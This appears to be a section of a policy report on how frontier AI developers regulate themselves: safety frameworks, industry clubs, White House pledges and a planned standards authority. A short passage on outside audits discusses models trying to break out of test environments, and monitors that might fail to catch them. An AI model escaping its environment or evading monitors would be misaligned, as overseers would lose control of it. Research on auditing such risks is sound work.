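Several frameworks address what happens if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is less specific, stating that the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others across the field adopt similar ones.

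Such clauses are defensible. If a dangerous capability is already available to everyone, withholding it from one company's customers prevents little harm. A company without such a clause could rewrite its framework anyway, perhaps with less explanation than OpenAI's clause requires.

These clauses can weaken safeguards across the industry as developers invoke them in response to one another. If one developer releases a model with weak safeguards, a second could relax its own to a slightly better level, and a third could then cite both. Each can truthfully say it added little risk, yet the industry ends up near the standard of its least careful member. Stelling and colleagues warn of the same collective weakening where companies measure risk relative to competitors. Meta's "uniquely enable" test could have this effect without any formal decision to relax safeguards, because a rival's release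 changes what counts as unique.

Anthropic's current policy has commitments that work in the opposite direction. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a model that crosses the R&D threshold, it will delay the model until it can make a strong case for safety or loses the lead. If every competitor near that threshold can make such a case, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay for as long as that takes. If only one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could reasonably adopt, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

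The promise to match careful competitors could solve the problem in game B if every firm made it. A firm that quit would get 9 until the others noticed. They would then quit too, and it would get 0 in every later round instead of 5. But each firm would need to see what the others were doing, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information. A single careless competitor near the threshold would also release Anthropic from the promise.

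### Anthropic meets its threshold

The R&D threshold was the first major test of the new policy. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said the indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR had access to the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

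Anthropic announced on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its current models. A day earlier, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

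Acting on a forecast lets a company respond earlier, since an acceleration can be measured only after the research that caused it. But it also makes the decision hard to check. METR reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models, and Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which models the company meant or how much acceleration it expected.

#### What the policy required

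Meeting the threshold triggered Anthropic's own list of safeguards, some of which were well under way, but didn't oblige the company to stop training or releasing models. Anthropic had launched its security research projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished building its system for finding jailbreaks on 6 October, almost three months early. In the November filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

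Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the R&D threshold. Because the November announcement concerned future models, it isn't clear that any current model qualifies. Anthropic's promise to delay if it is in the lead does cover a model that it will "imminently develop", but the promise applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would have trouble showing that with OpenAI and Google so close.

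#### A delay from outside the policy

Anthropic slowed down at the end of November but didn't attribute this to the threshold. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei presents these voluntary steps as a start towards following the law he proposes, which would extend the 14-day wait to 60 to 90 days.

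A six-week delay is a greater sacrifice than anything the policy required at the threshold. The size of the sacrifice is hard to judge because outsiders can't tell whether the company had other reasons to wait. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors didn't seem alarmed. One morning's trading proves little, but it doesn't support the fear that investors will punish any developer that slows down.

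### A real norm or a type of document

On one reading of this history, frontier developers have converged on a real norm. The best evidence is from 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested new models and could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues describe how all three added stronger security, limits on use and live monitoring. The companies worded their thresholds differently but reached much the same decision within months of one another. Anthropic also publishes its reasons for changing its policy, which suggests that people expect it to keep its promises. In November, it announced that it had met a threshold, although it could have waited for more data.

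The other reading is that companies have converged on a type of document. They adopted the same headings under deadline pressure, left the commitments vague and kept the right to change them. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments appeared to have weakened over time without a clear justification. On this view, Anthropic's November announcement is less impressive because the company had already removed the consequence that would have made it burdensome.

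Each reading is right about some of the promises. The leading American developers seem to expect one another to publish a framework, test for biological and cyber dangers, and add safeguards when the tests raise concerns. These safeguards cost money but still allow a company to sell its model. There is no comparable norm of stopping when the safeguards aren't good enough, and the company that made the best-known promise to stop has withdrawn it.

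| Measure | Score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Medium | Most leading American developers have a framework, but few Chinese ones do |
| Precision | Low | METR and Anthropic could not settle whether the July models had crossed a threshold, even with the same private data |
| Stringency | Low to medium | Tests led to real safeguards in 2025, but few companies clearly promise to give up a launch |
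| Verification | Low | METR's access to Anthropic's data is unusual, and Anthropic could redact what METR published |
| Cost of leaving | Low | Companies that missed the Seoul deadline or weakened a promise have mainly faced criticism |
| Durability | Medium for the documents, low for promises to pause | Anthropic's policy has survived eight revisions, but its unconditional promise to pause has not |

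The low score for precision is the most discouraging because the R&D threshold is one of the few that use a number. If two well-informed readers can't agree on whether a company has doubled its pace, they are unlikely to agree on whether a model gives "meaningful" help to a novice.

The score for the consequences of abandoning a framework is the most likely to change. California can now fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives those frameworks some force that public criticism did not. The risk of a fine also gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend that developers promise less.

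## Industry associations as clubs, and what makes members comply

A developer can rewrite its own safety framework. Companies can instead commit to rules through an industry association, a consortium that sets standards for its members. Such rules last only if members gain by following them and lose by breaking them.

### What members pay and what they get

Economists call something a club good if many people can use it at once but its owner can keep others out, like an uncrowded golf course. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) applies the idea to voluntary environmental programmes. Members bear the cost of polluting less, though everyone benefits. In return, they share a reputation among customers, investors and regulators that firms outside the programme can't claim.

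Outsiders might not believe a firm that announces it behaves well, and the firm could later change its mind. An association's rules are usually harder to change. At ISO, for example, a new standard needs the support of two-thirds of the members that helped develop it and three-quarters of all members that vote.

More members make a club better known, which is a mild network effect, but if every firm joins, membership doesn't help anyone identify the careful ones.

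#### Two ways to fail

In game B, the ten-firm prisoner's dilemma, a safety practice costs a firm 6, brings it a private gain of 2 and gives 1 to every other firm. Suppose the firms form a club that requires the practice. The club's reputation is worth 5 to each member if all members comply, and each member that doesn't comply lowers that value by 0.5.

| What one firm does while the other nine comply | Its payoff |
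|---|---|
| Joins and complies | 2 − 6 + 9 + 5 = 10 |
| Stays out | 9 |
| Joins and shirks | 9 + 4.5 = 13.5 |

The club's reputation is enough to make firms join, but not to make them comply. A member that shirks saves 4 and loses only 0.5, however many others shirk. If all ten members shirk, the reputation is worthless and every firm gets 0. An expelled firm loses the benefit of the reputation, but the threat of expulsion makes complying the better choice only if the club catches at least 78% of shirkers.

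The club could reduce the temptation to shirk by requiring less, but its rules may then achieve nothing. If outsiders notice that the rules are ineffective, the reputation is worth nothing and no firm has a reason to join. If they don't notice, and the rules cost only 1, all ten firms pay 1 for a reputation worth 5 without making anyone safer. Very strict rules don't work either, because a firm won't join if complying costs more than 7, the sum of its private gain and the value of the reputation.

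Potoski and Prakash list three remedies for shirking: outside audits, publication of members' results, and penalties. They also warn that outsiders may not reward firms for joining a club. Investors may instead just punish firms that stay out, and managers then find it hard to justify doing more than the minimum.

### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry had a strong motive to form a club. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

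The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it let companies set their own targets. Its pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in its first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

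King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox measured pollution using reports that plants must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. They added up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity. A pound of arsenic, for example, counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol, because the government requires spills to be reported at one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for the alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

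Firms that joined were dirtier than similar firms that didn't, and then improved more slowly. The gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, so the results are better evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm. Toxicity-weighted releases from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members improved faster.

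Members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their pollution more carefully. King and Lenox think it more likely that some firms joined for protection. Membership made careful and careless firms look alike, and a firm could cite it after an accident as proof of good intentions.

The programme may have done more to prevent accidents than to cut emissions. Between 1988 and 2001, members' plants had fewer accidents than comparable plants, with estimates ranging from about 0.7 to 3 fewer per 100 plants each year. That would fit game B, because an explosion destroys the firm's own property, so preventing one brings the firm a larger private gain than cutting emissions does.

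#### Outside certification

From 2005, the association required members to have outsiders certify their compliance. Two studies of the years 1996 to 2010 found no clear benefit, although certification should have made shirking harder. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants.

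Neither result rules out a small benefit. A likely explanation is that the auditors certified management systems. They could confirm that a company had a plan for reducing pollution, but the programme still set no limit on how much it could pollute.

Audits seem to work better when they support an exact rule that someone else enforces. ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, also requires outside audits and sets no pollution limits of its own. But Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, which studied about 3,700 US facilities, found that those certified to the standard complied better with government regulations, which are specific and carry fines.

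### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO says in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* that every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it continuously. INPO now has 22 members.

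#### Inspections and ratings

INPO inspects its members' plants, traditionally about every two years, with teams that include experienced staff from other operators. It also monitors operating data between visits. Ho Nieh, who chairs the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), said the process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

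After an inspection, INPO rates the plant on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the reports from the public, but at private meetings chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. Insurers also use INPO's assessments when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Operators can't easily switch to a more lenient insurer, because a single mutual company, owned by the operators, "essentially underwrites the entire" market for nuclear property insurance, according to a ratings agency quoted in Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024).

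Operators have a further reason to care about one another's plants. Under US liability law, they must all contribute to compensation if the damages from an accident at one plant exceed that plant's own insurance. Jack Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and says it is why the industry decided so quickly to set up INPO.

#### The regulator in the background

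INPO's private pressure has not always been enough. In the 1980s it repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. The NRC closed the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left in early 1988.

King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. The threat of disclosure is useful even if INPO seldom carries it out. It also explains some of INPO's secrecy, since plant staff may be less candid with inspectors if everything they admit could reach the regulator or the press.

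#### How the nuclear case differs

| Feature | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 firms in King and Lenox's sample, among some 1,500 | Every licensed operator, now 22 |
| Who checks | The company itself | Visiting teams with staff from other operators |
| What a poor performer loses | Standing among its peers | Standing, higher premiums and possibly its insurance |
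| Government backing | No regulator enforced the codes | A regulator that can close a plant |
| Cost of another member's accident | A worse reputation | A worse reputation, stricter regulation and a share of the compensation |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak in INPO's early years, when most utilities served their own areas at regulated prices |

With only two cases and six features, it is hard to say which difference matters most. The later history of Responsible Care suggests that outside checks aren't enough without exact rules and real penalties. Andrew King reached a similar view in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), writing that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members. They also tend to have impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules.

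INPO's effect is also uncertain. The United States has had no accident like Three Mile Island since 1979, but the NRC tightened its rules in the same period, and there are no non-members to compare with members. Operators also gain directly from running their plants well. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. In game B's terms, the private gain from much of what INPO asks for is close to its cost, so members need less pressure to comply.

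New companies will show how much INPO depends on these conditions. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Several others said they might join later, and an adviser to one said it was "too early" to commit. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, partly because it thinks the industry's safety culture is strong. That would make it rely more on INPO, even though some of the newest firms haven't joined.

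### Forum shopping

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission wanted the oil industry to create a self-policing body like INPO. *BP Deepwater Horizon*, Morse's summary for the British rail industry, stresses that the commission meant this body to supplement government regulation. The commission also wanted it to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group. In 2011, however, the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute.

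The economists Lerner and Tirole use "forum shopping" to mean a technology owner's search for a sympathetic standards body. In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), standards bodies differ in how much they favour owners over users. The owner chooses the friendliest body whose endorsement will still persuade users to adopt the technology.

For example, suppose buyers think half of all safety practices are adequate, and will trust a practice only if it is at least 70% likely to be adequate. Three bodies approve every adequate practice but differ in how many inadequate ones they also approve.

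| Body | Inadequate practices it approves | Approvals per 100 practices | Share of approved practices that are adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 80 | 62.5% |
| Moderate | 40% | 70 | 71% |
| Strict | 10% | 55 | 91% |

A company that isn't sure its practice is adequate will choose the moderate body, because buyers wouldn't believe the lenient body's approval and the strict body is more likely to refuse. If buyers were more trusting and initially thought 65% of practices were adequate, the lenient body's approval would raise their confidence in the company's practice to about 76%, and the company could go there instead. Companies that people already trust can therefore choose weaker scrutiny.

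The example assumes buyers know how lenient each body is. In AI safety they probably don't, because they would have to understand both the tests and the people who run them. A company could therefore choose a more lenient body than the model predicts and still be believed.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to develop and share safety practices for the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members fund the Forum and, with philanthropic donors, committed more than $10 million to a separate fund for safety research, a small sum for companies of their size.

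At its launch, the Forum opened membership to organisations that develop frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to its work. These conditions leave a lot to the judgement of existing members, whereas INPO's membership matches a list of licence holders.

#### What it has published

The Forum's reports mainly compare what its members already do. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) sets out the biological-weapons thresholds of all six members and finds that they are versions of the same test. Each company asks whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with other available resources.

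The members agree less on how to apply this test. Anthropic at the time used a fixed baseline, as OpenAI did. Anthropic's was the online resources of 2023, and it assumed attackers with funding and up to a year to spend. Amazon's baseline was whatever is currently public. A fixed year keeps the baseline from shifting but becomes less realistic with time. The Forum left the choice open. It also left "significant" undefined, and acknowledged that this makes companies' safety benchmarks harder to compare.

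The same disagreement appears in the Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. The paper weighs the danger of falling behind less careful rivals against "risk creep", the gradual loosening that clauses about rivals' releases could cause. An association is a natural place to settle this question because each company's best answer depends on what the others do. So far the Forum has described the options without asking its members to choose one.

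#### Whether it works as a club

The Forum doesn't yet offer much of the bargain that Potoski and Prakash describe. Its reports set no common minimum for members to meet, and membership does little for a developer's public reputation. When Boaz Barak criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a card, the developers he held up as examples included DeepSeek, which isn't a member.

The Forum also has little power to discipline its members. It has published no procedure for inspecting them or penalising those that break their own frameworks, and it isn't known to have done either. When Google was late publishing its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public criticism came from outside the Forum. If the Forum expelled a company, it would lose part of its funding and much of its coverage of the industry, while the company would keep its customers, computing power and insurance.

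Like INPO, the Forum has few members, which makes it easier for each to notice what the others do. The companies also share a reputation, since a disaster involving one company's model would probably bring stricter rules for all. But they compete much harder than utilities did in 1979, and no insurer or regulator is known to rely on the Forum's assessments.

It is probably more useful as a place to learn. Potoski and Prakash note that some firms break a club's rules because they don't know how to follow them, and testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons takes knowledge that few software companies had. In 2025 the members also signed an agreement to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying capabilities. Only members receive this information, which makes it a club good and gives firms a reason to join, but a company can receive it without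 making its own models safer.

Forum shopping is a minor concern as long as the Forum doesn't certify anyone. It would become serious if governments or large customers accepted membership as evidence of safety, because the companies under scrutiny would be funding the body that vouched for them.

### What competition law allows

Competition law limits the penalties an association of rivals can use to enforce its rules. The United States and the European Union both prohibit agreements between competitors that unduly restrict competition. King and Lenox cite such rules as one reason the chemical association had limited control over its members.

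Good intentions are not enough to defend an association that restricts competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings, but the court held that the society couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe.

Firms can also be held liable for how they influence a standard. In the early 1980s, US makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association responsible for the code and vote against allowing plastic conduit. The Supreme Court later upheld a verdict against one of the manufacturers.

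Antitrust limits can also protect safety, because rivals may agree to do less than they could. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million after finding that they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the technology to do so. An AI association therefore runs less legal risk if it sets a minimum that members are free to exceed.

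The legal risk depends on what AI developers agree to do together. Sharing a definition of a dangerous capability, or a warning about a new attack, leaves each company free to compete. Jointly deciding to delay new models is much riskier, because it restricts what customers can buy. Expelling a member carries a risk somewhere between these, and is harder to defend the more the company needs membership to do business. But the threat of expulsion won't deter a company from shirking if losing membership would hardly hurt it.

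Companies can avoid the problem by each acting alone. Anthropic's promise to match the precautions of careful competitors, for instance, requires no agreement with them, though authorities could still object if companies used public promises to coordinate. An association can also leave punishment to the state, as INPO did when it took its findings to the NRC. The planned standards authority for frontier AI will likewise have to find a regulator to enforce its rules or rely on penalties that competition law permits.

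## Voluntary pledges and the planned self-regulator for frontier AI

A developer makes a pledge when it promises the public or a government that it will test its models. Critics may complain if it skips the tests, but nobody is responsible for checking. Self-regulation requires a body with written rules, inspectors who check whether members follow them, and penalties for members that don't. The nuclear operators' institute has all of these, while the chemical industry's programme had rules in the 1990s but almost no checks or penalties.

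AI companies have made many pledges but have not yet built a self-regulator. In September 2026, six of them signed a new pledge at the White House, while three of the six were reportedly planning a body to set industry standards.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

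- have their own staff and outsiders try to make their models misbehave
- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can and can't do
- study AI's risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

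The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each question if its own documents showed that it had done what the question described.

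Two researchers separately graded all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. That agreement is modest for trained readers, since random answers to yes-or-no questions would match half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. For example, it is hard to say what a company must do to satisfy a promise of "protecting children". The commitments therefore score low on precision.

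The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% (25 out of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. This gap doesn't show that the Forum improved its members' behavior, because all six are large developers, and the commitments suited their business better than that of a company that mostly builds on other firms' models. The July 2023 signatories also outscored the September group by 69% to 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's practices were already closer to the commitments.

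#### The best-kept and worst-kept promises

Companies scored highest on content provenance, the promise to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. Half of them got full marks largely because they made no models that produce sound or images, so they had nothing to label. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other promise.

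The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none earned all three points. The study's summary gives the average score as 17% and its results section gives 22.9%. Only the lower figure can be right, because the average would have been just under 21% even if the other five companies had each earned two points.

Comparing 92% for provenance with 17% for weight security exaggerates the difference, because some signatories had few model weights to protect. The Forum's six members make a fairer comparison because they all build models. All six got full marks on provenance. The 17% average implies that all the companies together scored eight points on weight security. Forum members earned all eight, out of a possible 18 for the six of them, which is 44%.

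The answers to individual questions show a similar pattern.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses its models are not suited to | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Join a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
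| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company had joined a government-run consortium on AI safety, which was enough for the second row. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the government test their models directly.

#### Why costly and invisible promises fare worse

A report on what a model can do also advertises the model, so a company would probably publish one without any pledge. A programme to catch insider threats costs money, may annoy the staff it monitors, and is not visible to customers. A company that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to keep its promise to publish reports and neglect its promise to run an insider-threat programme, as in the ten-firm example where firms could gain by pretending.

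The study can't fully confirm this explanation, because it counted only what companies had disclosed. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company with excellent security might disclose nothing to avoid helping thieves, and would then score zero. So the 17% figure measures only the protection companies have disclosed, and the true level may be higher.

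Companies' second-worst result was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. They averaged 34%, and half scored zero. Secrecy is a weaker excuse here than for the worst result, because a reward scheme is useless if nobody hears of it. Such schemes needn't cost much, but they invite strangers to find embarrassing faults. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which company policies left outside researchers worried about legal reprisals.

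The last row of the table doesn't fit either explanation. Helping citizens understand AI is fairly cheap and easy to publicise, yet no company satisfied the graders. Vague wording may explain this.

The scores also don't measure how much the pledge changed what companies do, so a company can score well for carrying on as before. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done and what they would not have done otherwise.

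### The 2026 White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The text has fewer than 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

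1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

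Large companies already use much the same layers of checks to keep their accounts accurate. The 2023 commitments covered more subjects than the accord but included almost no checks. The accord is mostly about checks, but it does not specify how much risk the controls should allow.

#### Who signed

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the accord. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text, but neither company signed. Microsoft and Amazon were among the 16 companies that made the 2023 commitments. Five of those 16 signed the accord, and xAI was the only new signatory. The six signatories include most of the leading American developers, but the accord does not cover other companies that host or adapt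 their models.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the accord. The idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Six rivals accepted the text within days, so it probably did not require much of them. The Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

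The accord has no penalties, but Trump called it "morally binding". The text allows that its steps may one day become law. The signatories and the president's advisers disagreed about how much it settled. In Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls the accord only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks credits Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

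#### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. A government task force took charge of it and adopted a charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on five deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company will do | By the end of |
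|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the accord | January 2027 |

Dates make the accord easier to check. A journalist can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is, and the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks prompted several companies to publish. But Stan notes that the commitments are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

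The deadlines are also in an odd order, because each company will hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The statement calls these standards "internal," so each company may write its own.

### What an outside audit could establish

An audit of whether controls work could range from a short visit to years of monitoring. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

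At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and depend heavily on what the company tells them. This is roughly the most that companies allow today. At higher levels, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. Level 4 requires continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors, so that governments could rely on them in a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

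The accord doesn't specify a level, which matters for requirements such as the one that models not hack other systems. An auditor can read documents to establish that the company has monitoring software and a rule about using it, and can check logs to confirm that the software was running on the sampled days. Neither check establishes whether the software would catch a model trying to break out.

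The auditor has to run tests for that. If a model gets 300 chances to break out of a test environment and never does, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would break out in fewer than about 1% of such cases. But if the company's models face a million such cases in a year, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 break-outs. Ruling out rare failures takes far more tests, or monitoring of the model in actual use. The result also assumes that the model behaves the same way in actual use as in the tests.

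An auditor can't decide how much risk is acceptable. An honest audit against a company's own weak standard may only confirm that the company meets it, which is probably why outside certification did so little for the chemical industry. Even a numerical threshold can leave room for dispute, as METR and Anthropic found when they tried to judge whether AI had doubled the pace of research.

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor with six possible clients can't easily risk upsetting one. Accountants have the same problem. The American profession policed itself through peer review until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, after years of misleading accounts that its auditor had approved. Congress then created a board, under the securities regulator, to inspect the auditors of listed companies. AI auditors have no such inspector yet, though the body that Google,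 OpenAI and Anthropic have in mind might become one.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body when Amodei publicly called for joint work on testing and auditing in September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that work was under way, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

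The planned self-regulator is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to press reports cited in Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Nobody has publicly explained how it would enforce any of this.

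The companies first wanted the federal government to oversee the authority. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, so they went ahead without federal oversight. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against a standards body. Meta's opposition may have helped block the order, though the reports don't establish this.

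The accord that Zuckerberg later drafted also commits its signatories to meet regularly and agree on safety standards. The industry now has two possible forums for the same work, and the one Meta designed has fewer functions. Unlike the rival forums for Blu-ray and HD DVD, these two could coexist for years because there is little market pressure to choose one.

#### What gives FINRA its force

The founders modeled the self-regulator on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokers, the firms that buy and sell shares for the public. Its members fund it, and its power comes from federal law and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's securities regulator.

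FINRA membership is compulsory for almost every firm that trades securities with the public. FINRA's examiners visit members and can demand documents and testimony. A firm that breaks a rule may face a hearing, then a fine, suspension or expulsion. An expelled firm can't legally carry on its business. FINRA can also bar individuals from the industry. In 2021, FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million, partly for misleading them and for outages that locked them out of their accounts.

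The ten-firm club from the discussion of industry associations could catch far fewer shirkers and still deter shirking if firms had to be members to do business. In that example, a member gained 3.5 by shirking and lost only a reputation worth 4.5 if expelled, so the club had to catch at least 78% of shirkers. If expulsion also destroyed business worth 50, catching one in 15 would be enough. Compulsory membership also prevents brokers from avoiding strict rules by staying out, as firms in the club could.

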